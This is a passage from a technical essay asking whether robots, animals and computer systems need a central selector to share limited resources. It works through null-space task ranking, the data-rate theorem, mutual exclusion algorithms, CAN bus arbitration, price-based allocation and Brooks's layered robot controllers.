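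Keeping a fingertip on a doorbell fixes only three numbers instead of six, which leaves the same arm four spare degrees of freedom. This subtraction strictly applies only to demands for an exact value, and many everyday demands restrict the arm even less. Keeping the elbow away from a wall, for example, rules out only part of the elbow's arc, so an arm can often meet several demands of this kind at once.

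Whether demands conflict also depends on posture. Elias and Wen prove that every way of specifying the seventh degree of freedom breaks down in some postures, and near these an ordinary hand movement can require a dangerously large elbow movement. They offer a version that lets a designer place the bad postures out of the arm's reach. More generally, whether a robot can meet all its goals at once depends on its build, its current posture and the goals themselves (Petrič 2022, *Intelligent Robot Control*).

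### Repertoire size and active demands

These conditions concern only the tasks that are active together, not how many behaviours the robot could perform. So the imaginary animal with ten thousand behaviours had no conflict while only one was active. The motorised door has far fewer behaviours, but it has a conflict as soon as the commands to open and to close are both active.

A defender of the repertoire claim might answer that a larger repertoire at least makes conflicts more likely. It does if everything else stays the same, but everything else rarely does. Suppose that each of *N* behaviours is active with probability *p* at any moment, independently of the rest. The expected number of pairs active together is

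p² × N(N − 1)/2

If ten behaviours are independent and each is active half the time, an average of 11.25 pairs are active at once. With ten thousand behaviours, each active one ten-thousandth of the time, the average is about half a pair. The second system has a thousand times as many behaviours but far fewer occasions for conflict. Real behaviours aren't independent, since food and predators tend to turn up in particular places, which is another reason to look at which behaviours are active together.

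A better defence of unified control is that something has to keep the other 9,999 behaviours inactive, but a large repertoire does not by itself require a central selector to do this. Sometimes the surroundings keep conflicting behaviours from being triggered together. Tightening the grip on a slipping glass and letting go of a hot pan need opposite movements of the same hand, but the two events seldom coincide, so there is usually nothing to choose between. In other cases the behaviours suppress one another, as hunger and thirst do in the model by Marshall and colleagues. This settles a real conflict before it reaches the muscles.

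Every body also acts as one in a trivial sense, because its joints have only one set of speeds at any moment. If "unified behaviour" means only this, the repertoire claim is true even of the rope in a tug-of-war, which moves at a single speed while two teams pull it in opposite directions.

### Where the ranking comes from

When the active tasks conflict, the mathematics doesn't determine which should take priority. In the trolley example, the arm's length changes if an engineer ranks the hand first and the trolley second, but the hand stays where it is if the arm's length is ranked first and the trolley second. The same formula produces both results. The engineer could also drop the ranking and minimise the sum of the squared errors. The trolley and arm would then each move at about 0.067 metres per second and the hand at about 0.133, so the robot would miss all three targets by the same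 amount.

In practice, people supply the ranking. *CRISP* (2025), which presents controllers for robots that run on learned policies, puts the hand's task first and uses the null space to pull the joints towards a resting position. *ToMPC* (2026) describes the same method as a way to stop low-priority tasks from interfering with more important ones. *Learning Task Execution Hierarchies for Redundant Robots* (Adami, Synodinos and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert programmers normally set the order by hand, and it presents a way to automate this step. A user gives weights to goals such as precision, distance from obstacles and speed. A program then generates random rankings, scores each in simulation, and recombines and alters them until the scores stop improving. The rankings it found worked on a real two-armed mobile robot. The program scores rankings by the user's weights, so a person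 still decides how much each goal matters.

The ranking can also change while the robot is working, as Petrič notes. The equations describe a single instant. A hand can't hold a cup and a door handle at the same moment, but it can hold one and then the other, so demands that conflict at one instant may both be met over the next ten seconds. How much must go unmet depends on how long each demand can be delayed.

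These robots compute their joint speeds in one program, but the mathematics does not require central control. Any process that produces the right joint speeds satisfies the equations, including one in which separate controllers at the joints affect one another.

### Sharing a channel

A sensor or a communication line is a different kind of shared resource, because its limit is how fast it can carry information. For example, two carts might each balance a pole, with sensors on both sending readings over one radio link to a distant controller, which sends back corrections. If the link carries too few bits per second, at least one pole will fall.

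Control theorists can say exactly how few is too few, provided that the system is linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the controller's corrections. Such a system has modes, patterns of error that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor λ per step if the controller leaves them alone. A mode is unstable if its factor is larger than 1 in size. With a noiseless channel that carries *R* bits per step, a controller can stabilise the system only if

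R > sum of log₂|λᵢ| over the unstable modes

and any rate above this sum is enough, given a suitable way of encoding the readings. This is the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of it to Tatikonda and Mitter and to Hespanha and colleagues, and versions for systems subject to random disturbances to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter.

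If the first pole's error doubles at every step and the second's grows fourfold, the theorem requires more than log₂2 + log₂4 = 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. The controller's uncertainty can be drawn as a rectangle, with the first pole's possible errors along one side and the second's along the other. At each step one side doubles and the other quadruples, so the area grows eightfold. A message of *R* bits can pick out one of 2ᴿ smaller regions, which cuts the area by a factor of 2ᴿ at best. With 2 bits per step, the area at least doubles every time, whatever the code. With exactly 3 bits it can at best stay the same, so it can shrink only with more than 3.

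Four bits per step should therefore be enough, but no fixed split of whole bits shrinks both uncertainties. If each pole always gets 2, the first pole's uncertainty halves at every step while the second's stays the same. If the first always gets 1 and the second 3, the second's uncertainty halves while the first's stays the same. Alternating between these two splits works. Over two steps, the first pole's uncertainty grows by a factor of 4 and shrinks by a factor of 8, while the second's grows by a factor of 16 and shrinks by a factor of 32, so both halve. Longer schedules come closer to the limit. Over ten steps, 11 bits for the first pole and 21 for the second halve both uncertainties, at an average of 3.2 bits per step.

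The repertoire claim fails for channels as it does for arms. Adding a thousand modes that die away by themselves doesn't raise the required rate, because the sum covers only the unstable modes. Sahai and Mitter's theorem in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* implies that the demands on the channel come from the unstable modes, each of which requires it to carry a stream of messages reliably.

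The allocation claim gets more support, since a single total covers every unstable mode and bits that go to one pole can't also go to the other. At 3.2 bits per step, few bits can be wasted. But an engineer could set the timetable before the system starts, and nothing would have to weigh the poles against each other while it runs. At 10 bits per step, permanently giving each pole half would be more than enough. The limit also doesn't assume a single controller. Johnston (2012), in *Networked Control Systems with Unbounded Noise under Information Constraints*, studies systems with several sensors and one controller, and systems with one sensor and several controllers. In both, he achieves stability at rates that approach the theoretical minimum as the time between samples grows.

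On a noisy channel, a mistake about an unstable mode grows until the controller corrects it, so longer-lasting mistakes must be rarer. For the second pole, an error left uncorrected for *d* steps grows by a factor of 4ᵈ, and its square by 16ᵈ. To keep the average squared error bounded, the chance that a mistake survives must fall more than sixteenfold with each further step. Sahai and Mitter use a measure called anytime capacity to capture this requirement, since ordinary capacity doesn't require errors to become rarer at any particular speed. Moving bodies are also rarely linear. Close to a balance point, the same sum still gives the minimum rate, but *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that keeping a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from anywhere are fundamentally different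 problems.

### Free effectors at cross purposes

Coordination can fail even when there is no shortage of resources. Redgrave and colleagues describe an animal that walks forwards while looking backwards. The two tasks use different joints, so their equations have a common solution and the body can carry it out. The problem is the effect of doing both at once.

Let *a* be what the legs do, *b* what the neck does, and V(a, b) how well the animal fares as a result. If V(a, b) = f(a) + g(b), choosing the best action for each effector separately maximizes V. The values of walking and looking don't add in this way, because the best direction to look depends on where the legs are going. The same holds for movements in sequence, which Redgrave and colleagues also mention. If a hand brings food to the mouth before the mouth opens, the timing is wrong even though the movement used no effector that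 another process needed.

Extra effectors don't always resolve a conflict. They may in the case of walking and looking, where an animal with a second pair of eyes could look both ways, so that conflict may be a matter of scarcity after all. But when two hands carry a tray of glasses, each hand is free to move up or down, and the glasses slide off if one rises faster than the other. A third hand wouldn't help, because it could tip the tray too.

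The tray produces a conflict in the strict sense if keeping it level is an active demand. Each hand has its own target height, and the two heights must also be equal, which makes three demands on two degrees of freedom. But if nothing in the system responds to the tilt, the glasses slide off even though no active demands conflict. A mechanism that only settles competition for effectors would therefore never detect the problem.

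Redgrave and colleagues describe a hierarchy of control for sorting good combinations from bad ones. The highest level selects the general course of action, the middle level a pattern of coordinated movements to carry it out, and the lowest the muscle activity that produces those movements. Five sets of muscles with four options each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and an advantage of the hierarchy is that a choice at a higher level can exclude most of them before the muscles compete.

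A hierarchy is one way to make the movements of different effectors depend on each other. Two hands can keep the tray level more simply if each rises a little whenever its own side dips. Each hand then responds to the other's movements through the tray, so no third component has to compare their heights.

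## Sharing a resource without a central selector

Two people can level a tray together because each feels the other's movements through it. Programs that share a printer have no such contact, and if two print at once, the lines of their documents come out mixed together. Edsger Dijkstra faced this problem in the early 1960s while building an operating system called THE, as Lamport recounts in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms* (2021).

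The printer is a good test of the claim that competition for a limited resource requires one system-wide allocation of it. The claim is trivially true if the allocation is just the history of which program used the printer when, since a printer that serves one program at a time has only one such history. It is interesting only if it means that some component has to work out the allocation for all the others.

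### Mutual exclusion

In *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control*, Dijkstra (1965) considered N computers that communicate only by reading and writing a common memory. Each repeatedly reaches a "critical section", a stretch of its program during which it uses the shared resource. The mutual exclusion problem is to ensure that no two computers are in their critical sections at once. Dijkstra also required that no computer have permanent priority and that a computer that stops outside its critical section not block the rest. A solution could not assume anything about the computers' relative speeds, or allow the computers to defer to each other forever, which Dijkstra called "After you"-"After you" blocking.

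In his solution, each computer has a flag that the others can read, and the memory also holds a single number, the turn. With some details tidied up, it works like this:

1. A computer that needs the resource checks whether the turn is its own number.
2. If it isn't, the computer keeps its flag down and checks whether the computer whose turn it is has any need of the resource. If not, it writes its own number as the turn. Either way, it goes back to step 1.
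3. If the turn is its own, it raises its flag and then reads all the other flags. If any is up, it goes back to step 1. If all are down, it uses the resource.
4. When it has finished, it lowers its flag.

Two computers can't use the resource at the same time. Each must raise its flag before reading the others, so whichever raised its flag later would have found the other's already up. They also can't all block one another for ever. As long as no computer is using the resource, the turn soon settles on one of those waiting, the rest keep their flags down, and that computer uses it. But as Lamport points out, Dijkstra's method allows one computer to use the resource again and again while another waits for ever.

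No component in this system receives the requests and picks one. The system still has a central part, the memory cell that records whose turn it is. Every computer depends on that cell, and if it fails, they all stop.

### The bakery algorithm

Leslie Lamport removed this dependence in 1974 with a method based on shops where customers take numbered tickets. An actual ticket machine would be a process that could never stop, which Dijkstra's conditions rule out, as Lamport (2015) explains in *The Computer Science of Concurrency*. So each process makes its own ticket:

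1. It posts a notice that it is choosing a number.
2. It reads everyone else's number, and writes down a number one higher than the highest.
3. It takes down the notice.
4. It goes through the other processes one by one. For each, it waits until that process is not choosing, and then waits as long as that process has a lower number. If their numbers are equal, the process that comes earlier in a fixed list of names goes first.
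5. It uses the resource, then sets its number to zero, which means that it isn't waiting.

Suppose Ann's program is printing with ticket 4 when Bob's and Cath's programs arrive together. Both read 4 and write 5. When Ann's program finishes, Bob's goes next because his name comes earlier in the list.

The method fails without the notice in step 1. Bob's program might read 4 and then stall before writing its 5. Cath's program writes 5, reads Bob's number as still zero, and starts to print as soon as Ann's has finished. Bob's program then resumes, writes 5, and starts printing too, because Bob comes before Cath on the list of names used to break ties. With the notice up, Cath's program would have waited for Bob's to finish choosing its number.

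In the bakery algorithm, each process writes only to its own memory, and the others can continue when one fails. The algorithm works even if a process reads a ticket number while it is changing and gets a wrong value. Lamport's example is a ticket changing from 9 to 10 that another process reads as 2,496. So the algorithm doesn't rely on a lower-level mechanism that gives processes exclusive access to the tickets. Lamport notes that experts considered this impossible in 1973, and that some still did in 1990.

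The bakery algorithm is a counterexample to the strong form of the allocation claim, that sharing a limited resource requires a central selector. Each process gets the resource in turn, and no component decides for the others. But the processes must follow a common rule, and each must be able to read what all the others have written.

### What no method can avoid

James Burns and Nancy Lynch proved that if processes can only read and write shared memory, any mutual exclusion method for *n* processes needs at least *n* shared memory cells, or registers. *Covering Arguments*, a textbook chapter, gives the general proof, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Distributed Algorithms* (2009) works through the simplest case, two processes with one register.

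If the first process runs alone and is frozen just before its first write, it has left no trace. The second process therefore reads the register as it would in an idle system and enters its critical section. When the first process resumes, it overwrites whatever the second left in the register, so it detects no other process and enters as well. With three processes and two registers, two frozen processes can overwrite every trace of the third, and induction extends the argument to any number. The argument holds for registers of any size. According to the MIT notes, a group at Bell Labs was trying to use only a few registers for many processes until Gadi Taubenfeld told them that it couldn't be done.

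The theorem requires enough places for competing processes to leave marks that others can't erase by accident, but nothing has to collect the marks. Burns's algorithm reaches the minimum with one yes-or-no flag per process. Fan and Lynch (2006), in *An Ω(n log n) Lower Bound on the Cost of Mutual Exclusion*, proved that the number of memory accesses must grow at least as fast as *n* log *n*, even when the repeated checks of a waiting process aren't counted.

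Stronger hardware reduces the number of shared bits needed. Most computers have an instruction that sets a bit to 1 and returns its old value in one indivisible step. With this instruction, one shared bit is enough for any number of processes. A process that gets back a 0 may enter, and it resets the bit when it leaves. Programmers nearly always use locks of this kind, and Lamport says that the algorithms without them were too impractical for the THE system. The shared bit is a modest concession to centralisation, because it records only whether the resource is in use, not who needs it or how badly. It also doesn't make the system fair. To guarantee that no process is overtaken more than a fixed number of times, the shared variable must have at least *n* possible values for *n* processes, so ten processes need four bits.

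Whatever the sharing method, when two processes race for a resource, something has to settle which came first. Lamport calls a device that does this an arbiter. He says it can take arbitrarily long to decide, although a very long delay is extremely unlikely in a well-designed one. He thinks this is a law of nature, not a defect of any particular model. But an arbiter can be a tiny circuit that handles a single pair of signals, and one system can contain many. A system whose users follow a fixed order, such as one process that always fills a buffer slot before another empties it, has no race and needs no arbiter.

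### Breaking a tie

The bakery algorithm breaks ties by name. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, used Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle to show that something has to break ties. Philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat but can pick up only one at a time. They all follow the same program, start in the same state, and have no central memory or manager.

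Suppose the program is deterministic, so that the same situation always leads to the same action. An unhelpful scheduler can then go around the table repeatedly, letting each philosopher take one step. If the first picks up the left chopstick, so do all the others. After each full round, all the philosophers are again in the same state. If one of them had two chopsticks at that point, all of them would, and there aren't enough chopsticks for that, so nobody ever eats.

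Lehmann and Rabin then give each philosopher a coin. A hungry philosopher tosses it to choose a side, waits for the chopstick on that side and picks it up. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first one down and tosses again. With probability one, the symmetry eventually breaks and somebody eats, even under the worst possible schedule, including one based on every past toss. A particular philosopher can still starve, and preventing that takes a more elaborate program.

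The same limit applies to mutual exclusion. Cohen, Lehmann and Pnueli showed in *Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem* that when each process can write only to its own memory, no symmetric solution is deterministic, although probabilistic ones exist. The bakery algorithm therefore needs its list of names to break the symmetry between processes. The hunger and thirst model of Marshall and colleagues had a similar weakness, since two exactly equal deficits would have left the animal motionless.

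*Preserving Asymmetry by Symmetric Processes and Distributed Fair Conflict Resolution* (Chandy and Misra, 1983) lists names, chance and a central manager as ways to break a tie, and adds a fourth, the starting positions of the resources. In its version of the dining philosophers problem, neighbours share a fork, which becomes dirty when someone eats with it. A hungry philosopher asks for any missing forks. A neighbour who isn't eating must clean a dirty fork and hand it over, but may keep a clean one until after the next meal. Whoever ate more recently therefore gives way. All the forks start out dirty, and someone has to place them so that the order of precedence doesn't run in a circle, as it would if everyone at a round table started with the fork on their left. After a proper start, the order never becomes circular, and every hungry philosopher eventually eats. A meal requires at most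 two messages for each fork, and nobody has to know what is happening on the far side of the table.

Lehmann and Rabin's theorem requires some difference between the competitors, but not a central selector. Such differences are common in animals, because no two nerve cells are exactly alike and their activity is noisy.

### Messages on one wire

In a car's Controller Area Network (CAN), the brakes, engine and other units send messages along the same pair of wires. They share the wires by giving each message a different name, a binary identifier at its start. A lower number means higher priority. Real identifiers have 11 or 29 bits, according to CAN in Automation's *Classical Controller Area Network (CAN)*, but four bits are enough to show the method.

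The electronics make a 0 override a 1, so the wire carries a 0 if any unit sends a 0. Each unit compares what it sends with what the wire carries, and stops if it has sent a 1 and detects a 0. Suppose three units start at the same moment with the identifiers 0101, 0110 and 0100.

| Bit | 0101 sends | 0110 sends | 0100 sends | Wire carries | Drops out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
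| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0110 |
| 4 | 1 | silent | 0 | 0 | 0101 |

The wire has now carried 0100, the same bits the winner sent. Texas Instruments calls the method nondestructive because the winner continues with its message. The contest takes no extra time because the identifier is already part of the message. The losers try again when the wire is free.

The wire combines the signals, and each unit applies the same simple rule to the result, so no component reads the three identifiers and picks the lowest. Bosch (1991) lists "multimaster" among the properties of CAN, meaning that no single unit is in charge of the wire. But the identifiers rank all messages on a common scale, and engineers set those priorities when they designed the car, so it is fair to say that they made the central decision years earlier. The method doesn't require priorities to be fixed in advance.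 If each unit sent a number that reflected its present urgency, followed by its name to break ties, the same wire would select the most urgent demand of the moment.

Radio shows what happens with much less coordination. In ALOHA, a network that the University of Hawaii put into operation in 1971, stations transmitted whenever they had something to send and tried again if no acknowledgement came back. Assume that the stations start messages of equal length at random moments, at an average rate of *G* per message length. A message gets through only if no other begins during the message length before it or the one after it starts. The chance of that is e⁻²ᴳ, so the fraction of the channel's time that carries successful messages is

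S = G e⁻²ᴳ

This is highest when *G* = ½, where it equals 1/(2e), or about 18%. If stations send more often, collisions destroy more messages than the extra transmissions add. If every station instead waits for the next tick of a shared clock before transmitting, messages overlap either completely or not at all. This halves the period in which another transmission can cause a collision, so S = G e⁻ᴳ, and the maximum doubles to 1/e, or about 37%.

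Coordination is therefore valuable, and a central planner that assigned slots to busy stations could fill the whole channel. But CAN avoids this waste without a planner, so the lack of one is not what causes it. CAN units detect a collision as it happens and determine which one must yield. They can do this because a signal crosses the car in much less time than one bit lasts, which is not true of radio stations that are far apart and send quickly.

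### Allocation by price

A printer or a wire serves one user at a time. Energy, processing time and working memory can be divided, so a system has to settle how much each process should get. Markets divide resources using prices, and the same method works inside a machine.

Suppose two processes share 8 units of energy. An amount *x* is worth 3 log *x* to the first, and an amount *y* is worth log *y* to the second, using natural logarithms. Each faces a price *p* per unit and requests the amount that maximises its value minus what it pays. For the first process, a little more energy is worth 3/*x* per unit, so it requests the amount at which 3/*x* = *p*, which is 3/*p* units. The second likewise requests 1/*p* units.

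At a price of 1, the two processes request 3 units and 1 unit, which leaves half of the 8 available units of energy unused. At a price of 0.25, they request 12 and 4, twice the supply. At 0.5, they request 6 and 2, which matches the supply exactly. A simple rule finds this price by raising it when total requests exceed the supply and lowering it when they fall short. Because the rule uses only the total of the requests, it can be applied without knowing how either process uses its energy.

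Both processes face the same price, which reflects how scarce energy is in the whole system. Neither process computes the other's share, and the mechanism that changes the price doesn't choose anyone's share either, so there can be a system-wide signal without anyone planning the allocation. The method relies on each process's needs becoming less pressing as it gets more, and on requests that reflect those needs truthfully. An indivisible resource, such as a mouth, can't be split between two processes, so its price has to rise until only one bidder remains, as in an auction.

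### Pressure towards a single scale

At shares of 6 and 2, an extra unit of energy is worth the same to both processes, 3/6 = 0.5 to the first and 1/2 = 0.5 to the second. Economists call this the marginal value. If each process had 4 units instead, the marginal values would be 0.75 and 0.25, and moving a small amount of energy from the second to the first would add more value than it removed. Such an improvement is possible whenever the marginal values differ, as long as both processes have something to give up. So evolution, training or an engineer that favours efficient systems will tend to make the marginal values equal.

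A system that has done this behaves as if it were maximising one quantity, 3 log x + log y. This is the best argument that efficiency forces a kind of unity, and it applies even to a system with no central selector. But it establishes unity only in the system's pattern of behaviour. Spurrett's distinction between two meanings of "common currency" implies that an observer can describe choices by a single ranking even if nothing in the system represents one.

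The argument also assumes that the two processes' values are on the same scale. Without that assumption, an even split of the energy is no more wasteful than any other complete split, because changing it would help one process and harm the other. Without a common scale, a complete split can be wasteful only if there is a second resource to trade. If the first process would give up two seconds of processing time for a unit of energy, and the second would accept one second for it, both gain by trading at a rate in between. In an efficient system no such trades remain, so the two processes have the same exchange rate between time and energy. But many divisions have this property, so efficiency doesn't determine how much weight each process gets.

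John Wentworth uses this kind of gap to argue against assuming a single utility function, a formula that scores every outcome so that the system always prefers the higher score. His essay *Why Subagents?* describes someone who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and both toppings to one, but won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. No single utility function describes these preferences. If the two toppings had equal scores, the person should accept a swap that came with a small bonus. Yet nobody can exploit this person by charging a fee for each of a series of trades that ends where it began, because their preferences don't form a circle.

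The preferences are easy to describe as those of a two-member committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. Wentworth argues that such committees can represent any non-circular preferences, though some need more than two members. His main real-world example is a financial market, which is hard to exploit but in general has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. He suspects that humans behave more like such a committee than like a single maximiser.

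The committee is only a way of representing preferences. A central selector with a rule against certain trades would make the same choices, so the choices don't reveal the mechanism behind them. Vetoes can also leave the members worse off by their own standards. Suppose one trade lowers the first member's utility by 1 and raises the second's by 3, and a later trade does the reverse. With vetoes, the committee rejects both, although accepting both would leave each member better off by 2. Members who foresaw this would agree in advance to accept small losses in some trades for larger gains in others. The more such agreements they make, the more the committee acts on a fixed exchange rate between its members' interests, which amounts to a single utility function. So there is pressure towards a single scale, but its strength depends on whether the parts of the system can make and keep agreements.

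Herbert Simon had already questioned whether animals are under that much pressure to be efficient. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), he described a creature that wanders, sees a short distance ahead, and stores the food it finds. To survive, it needs only to find more food before its store runs out. If each new spot has a 1% chance of containing food, and the creature sees ten new spots per move and can make 50 moves on a full store, its chance of finding nothing in time is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If its store lasted 100 moves, the chance would be about 0.004%.

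Simon extended the model to several needs. A creature with enough storage can meet each need when the store for it falls below some level, without using a utility function or calculating how much water a mouthful of food is worth. This works because resources are plentiful in its surroundings relative to how much it can store. In harsher surroundings, it would die if it followed the same rules, and it would again be under pressure to weigh its needs against each other.

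### A centre that only adds

Some designs do have a centre but leave almost all the work to the parts. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars presented one in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions are best. Russell and Zimdars divide it into several learners, each with its own kind of reward. For every available action, each learner reports a number, the total future reward of its own kind that it expects if the system takes that action now. An arbiter adds up the reports and picks the action with the highest sum. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises

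Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

where *s* is the present situation.

Whether this works depends on what the learners assume about the future. Suppose an animal has food on its left, water on its right and a juicy fruit ahead, but can reach only one of them. The food is worth 10 to the feeding learner, the water is worth 10 to the drinking learner, and the fruit is worth 6 to each. The animal can also wait, and rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay.

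Suppose each learner estimates values as if it alone will control the animal's later actions. Waiting is then worth 9 to the feeding learner, because the animal would go to the food on the next step, and 9 to the drinking learner, because the animal would go to the water. The sums are 10 for the food, 10 for the water, 12 for the fruit and 18 for waiting, so the animal waits. The sums are the same on the next step, so it keeps waiting. It starves with all three within reach because each learner's estimates leave out the other's influence on later actions.

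The solution is for every learner to learn from what the whole system actually does. At first the animal keeps waiting and gets nothing, so both learners' values for waiting fall until the animal chooses the fruit instead. Once it regularly takes the fruit, waiting is worth 5.4 to each learner, a total of 10.8, which is still less than the fruit's 12. Russell and Zimdars showed that, with enough exploration, learning this way and summing the values leads to the behaviour that maximises the system's total reward.

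The arbiter is a central selector, but it has no goals and does not learn. The important unity is in how the parts learn, since each has to take account of what the others cause the system to do. Q-decomposition also needs rewards to be on a common scale, because adding the reports makes sense only if a unit of food reward counts the same as a unit of water reward.

### The case for a centre, counted in wires

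The best general argument for a central selector is that it needs fewer connections. Redgrave and colleagues take this argument from the ethologist David McFarland and from Snaith and Holland, who compared the n(n − 1) links needed for mutual inhibition with the 2n needed for a central selector. For ten behaviours, that is 90 links against 20, and adding an eleventh takes 20 new links with mutual inhibition but only two with a selector. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so Redgrave and colleagues expect evolution to favour the design with fewer links when the competitors are spread across the brain. They use this argument to support their hypothesis about the basal ganglia.

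The arithmetic is right, but the comparison leaves out other designs that need few connections. On a shared bus like CAN, each of the ten competitors needs one connection to the wire, or two if sending and sensing count separately, for a total of 10 or 20. An eleventh competitor adds one or two more. The bus needs as few connections as the central selector, but no single component on it selects the winner.

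A single inhibitory unit is another cheap design, and one that nerve cells could plausibly build. Every competitor excites the unit, and the unit inhibits every competitor equally, which takes 2n links. Let competitor *i* have a drive *sᵢ* and an activity *aᵢ*, and let the inhibition *I* be *k* times the total activity:

aᵢ = sᵢ − I, or zero if that is negative

I = k × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

With drives of 5, 4 and 2 and k = 9, the shared inhibition I settles at 4.5. The strongest competitor has an activity of 0.5 and the others are silent. If the second drive were 4.8 instead of 4, two competitors would remain partly active. Stronger inhibition would silence the weaker one. Self-excitation could do the same, and adding it to each of ten competitors would bring the total to 30 links, still far fewer than the 90 needed for every competitor to inhibit every other directly.

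The inhibitory unit is central in that every competitor connects to it and the competition fails if it fails. But it receives only a total, sends the same signal to every competitor, and has no information about which one is winning. Much like the price of energy, its signal rises with total demand until only the strongest competitor is left. The wiring argument therefore supports having some kind of hub, but it doesn't show that the hub has to compare the competitors and choose one.

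Mutual inhibition also doesn't always need the full 90 links, because only behaviours that compete for the same resource have to inhibit each other. If five of the ten use the legs and five use the mouth, two separate networks need 5 × 4 + 5 × 4 = 40 links. The extra links also let the strength of inhibition vary between pairs of behaviours, which a hub with a uniform signal can't do. Redgrave and colleagues acknowledge that a designer or evolution can tune each link separately, so that, for example, escape suppresses feeding strongly and grooming weakly.

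Redgrave and colleagues also argue from modularity. When selection depends on the links among the behaviours themselves, changing one behaviour can disrupt the whole competition. With a separate selector, evolution or an engineer can improve either the behaviours or the selection without disturbing the other. A bus offers some of this advantage, since a new unit only has to follow the protocol. But every unit contains its own copy of the rule, so a change to the rule has to be made in all of them rather than once in a central selector.

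A selector can also take account of combinations, which neither the bus nor the inhibitory unit does. They find the strongest single demand, but the strongest demand on the legs may work badly with the strongest demand on the neck. The arbiter in Q-decomposition avoids this problem by adding up the learners' scores for each whole-body action, but every learner then has to score every combination, unless a higher level of control has already excluded most of them.

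## Robots and software agents built with and without a central selector

Counting connections shows which design needs less wiring, but building a design is the surest way to find out whether it works. Even if a robot beats its rivals at a task, that doesn't prove its design is necessary, because the best version of a rival design may not exist yet.

### Robots made of layers

In most mobile robots of the early 1980s, sensor readings went into a model of the world, a planner used the model to choose actions, and another program carried them out. Rodney Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work by behaviour instead. Each layer of the controller links sensing to action and adds one ability. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the next makes it wander, and the one above that sends it to explore distant places. Brooks listed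 eight layers, up to one that reasons about how objects behave, but had built only the first two and part of the third.

Each layer consists of small modules that send messages to one another along fixed wires and share no memory. A higher layer can suppress a message on its way into a lower layer's module, replacing it with a different message for a set time, or inhibit a message on its way out, blocking it. Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture because the higher layers subsume, or take over, the roles of the lower ones. The lower layers keep running, so if a higher layer fails to produce anything in time, the robot falls back on simpler behaviour.

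The first two layers share the robot's wheels as follows:

1. Twelve sonars measure the distance to nearby objects. A module treats each object as a force that pushes the robot away, and adds up the forces.
2. When the total is large, a second module in the bottom layer commands the wheels to turn and move away. A third halts the robot if something is directly ahead.
3. In the wandering layer, a module picks a new heading about every ten seconds.
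4. Another module combines this heading with the push from the obstacles, and its command replaces the bottom layer's command to move away.

The robot therefore wanders without hitting things, although no module weighs wandering against safety. It also has a simple lock on its wheels, so once a movement starts, the module that turns the robot ignores new commands until the movement ends. The module that detects collisions can still stop the robot during that time.

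With only the bottom layer running, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives. With the second layer added, it set off in random directions. With part of the third added, it headed for the most distant point its sonars could find, steering around people who walked in front of it. Sometimes a faulty reading put the goal behind a wall, and the robot stopped where the attraction of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. After a few seconds, another module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal.

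Brooks concluded that a mobile robot has "no need for a central control module". That was true for this robot, which spent a few hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room. Its layers shared a single set of wheels and settled their conflicts over them by distributed arbitration. However, Brooks had decided in advance which messages would override which, as car engineers do when they give priorities to the messages on a CAN bus. The robot's goals also rarely conflicted, since exploring a room and avoiding its furniture are mostly compatible.

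### Why fixed priorities become hard to set

The approach did well at first. Robots that built world models were slow to move, while Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls Brooks's robots "zipping around the lab like R2D2". The most ambitious of these was Herbert, designed to find drinks cans in an office and bring them back. Gat knew of no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a mistake, and judged in 1998 that no later robot of this type had matched its abilities.

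Gat quotes a critique by Hartley, who had tried the method. Higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers can't design them separately, and even a small change near the bottom can require redesigning the whole controller. Calling one behaviour "higher" than another is also sometimes artificial, and sometimes the lower one should take priority.

Suppose, for example, that feeding can always suppress drinking in the animal with three needs. The animal will then eat even when it is very thirsty and only slightly hungry. A designer can correct this by switching off the feeding module whenever thirst exceeds hunger, but the feeding module then has to measure thirst as well. For each new behaviour, the designer must decide when it should take priority over each existing one. Ten behaviours make 45 pairs, and which behaviour should win in each pair may depend on circumstances.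 Brooks recognised that priorities depend on context, and gave the example of a robot inspecting a railway line, which should leave the track when it hears a train but must still keep its balance while doing so.

Gat contrasts Herbert with Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989 that collected foam cups and carried them to a light bulb. Tooth and an outdoor robot with the same kind of controller ran dozens of trials without failing. In both, the higher layers sent the lower layers instructions or advice rather than overriding the lower layers' results. Gat admits that Herbert had a much harder job, so the difference in reliability can't be attributed to design alone.

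At about the same time, three groups developed three-part controllers more or less independently. Fast feedback loops connect sensors to motors, a slow planner works out later actions, and a sequencer between them selects which loops should run. The sequencer is much closer to a central selector than anything in Brooks's robot. Gat, who designed one of these systems, attributes the similarity to how the parts use memory. In his account, the loops need almost none, the sequencer keeps track of the past, and the planner makes predictions about the future. The groups agreed less about which part should be in charge. In one version the planner directs the sequencer, while in Gat's the sequencer directs the planner.

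This history is good evidence that a sequencer helps people program robots for complicated tasks. It is weaker evidence that scarcity forces unified control, because Tooth and Herbert each had one body too, and the growing number of rules that builders had to get right strained the layered design.

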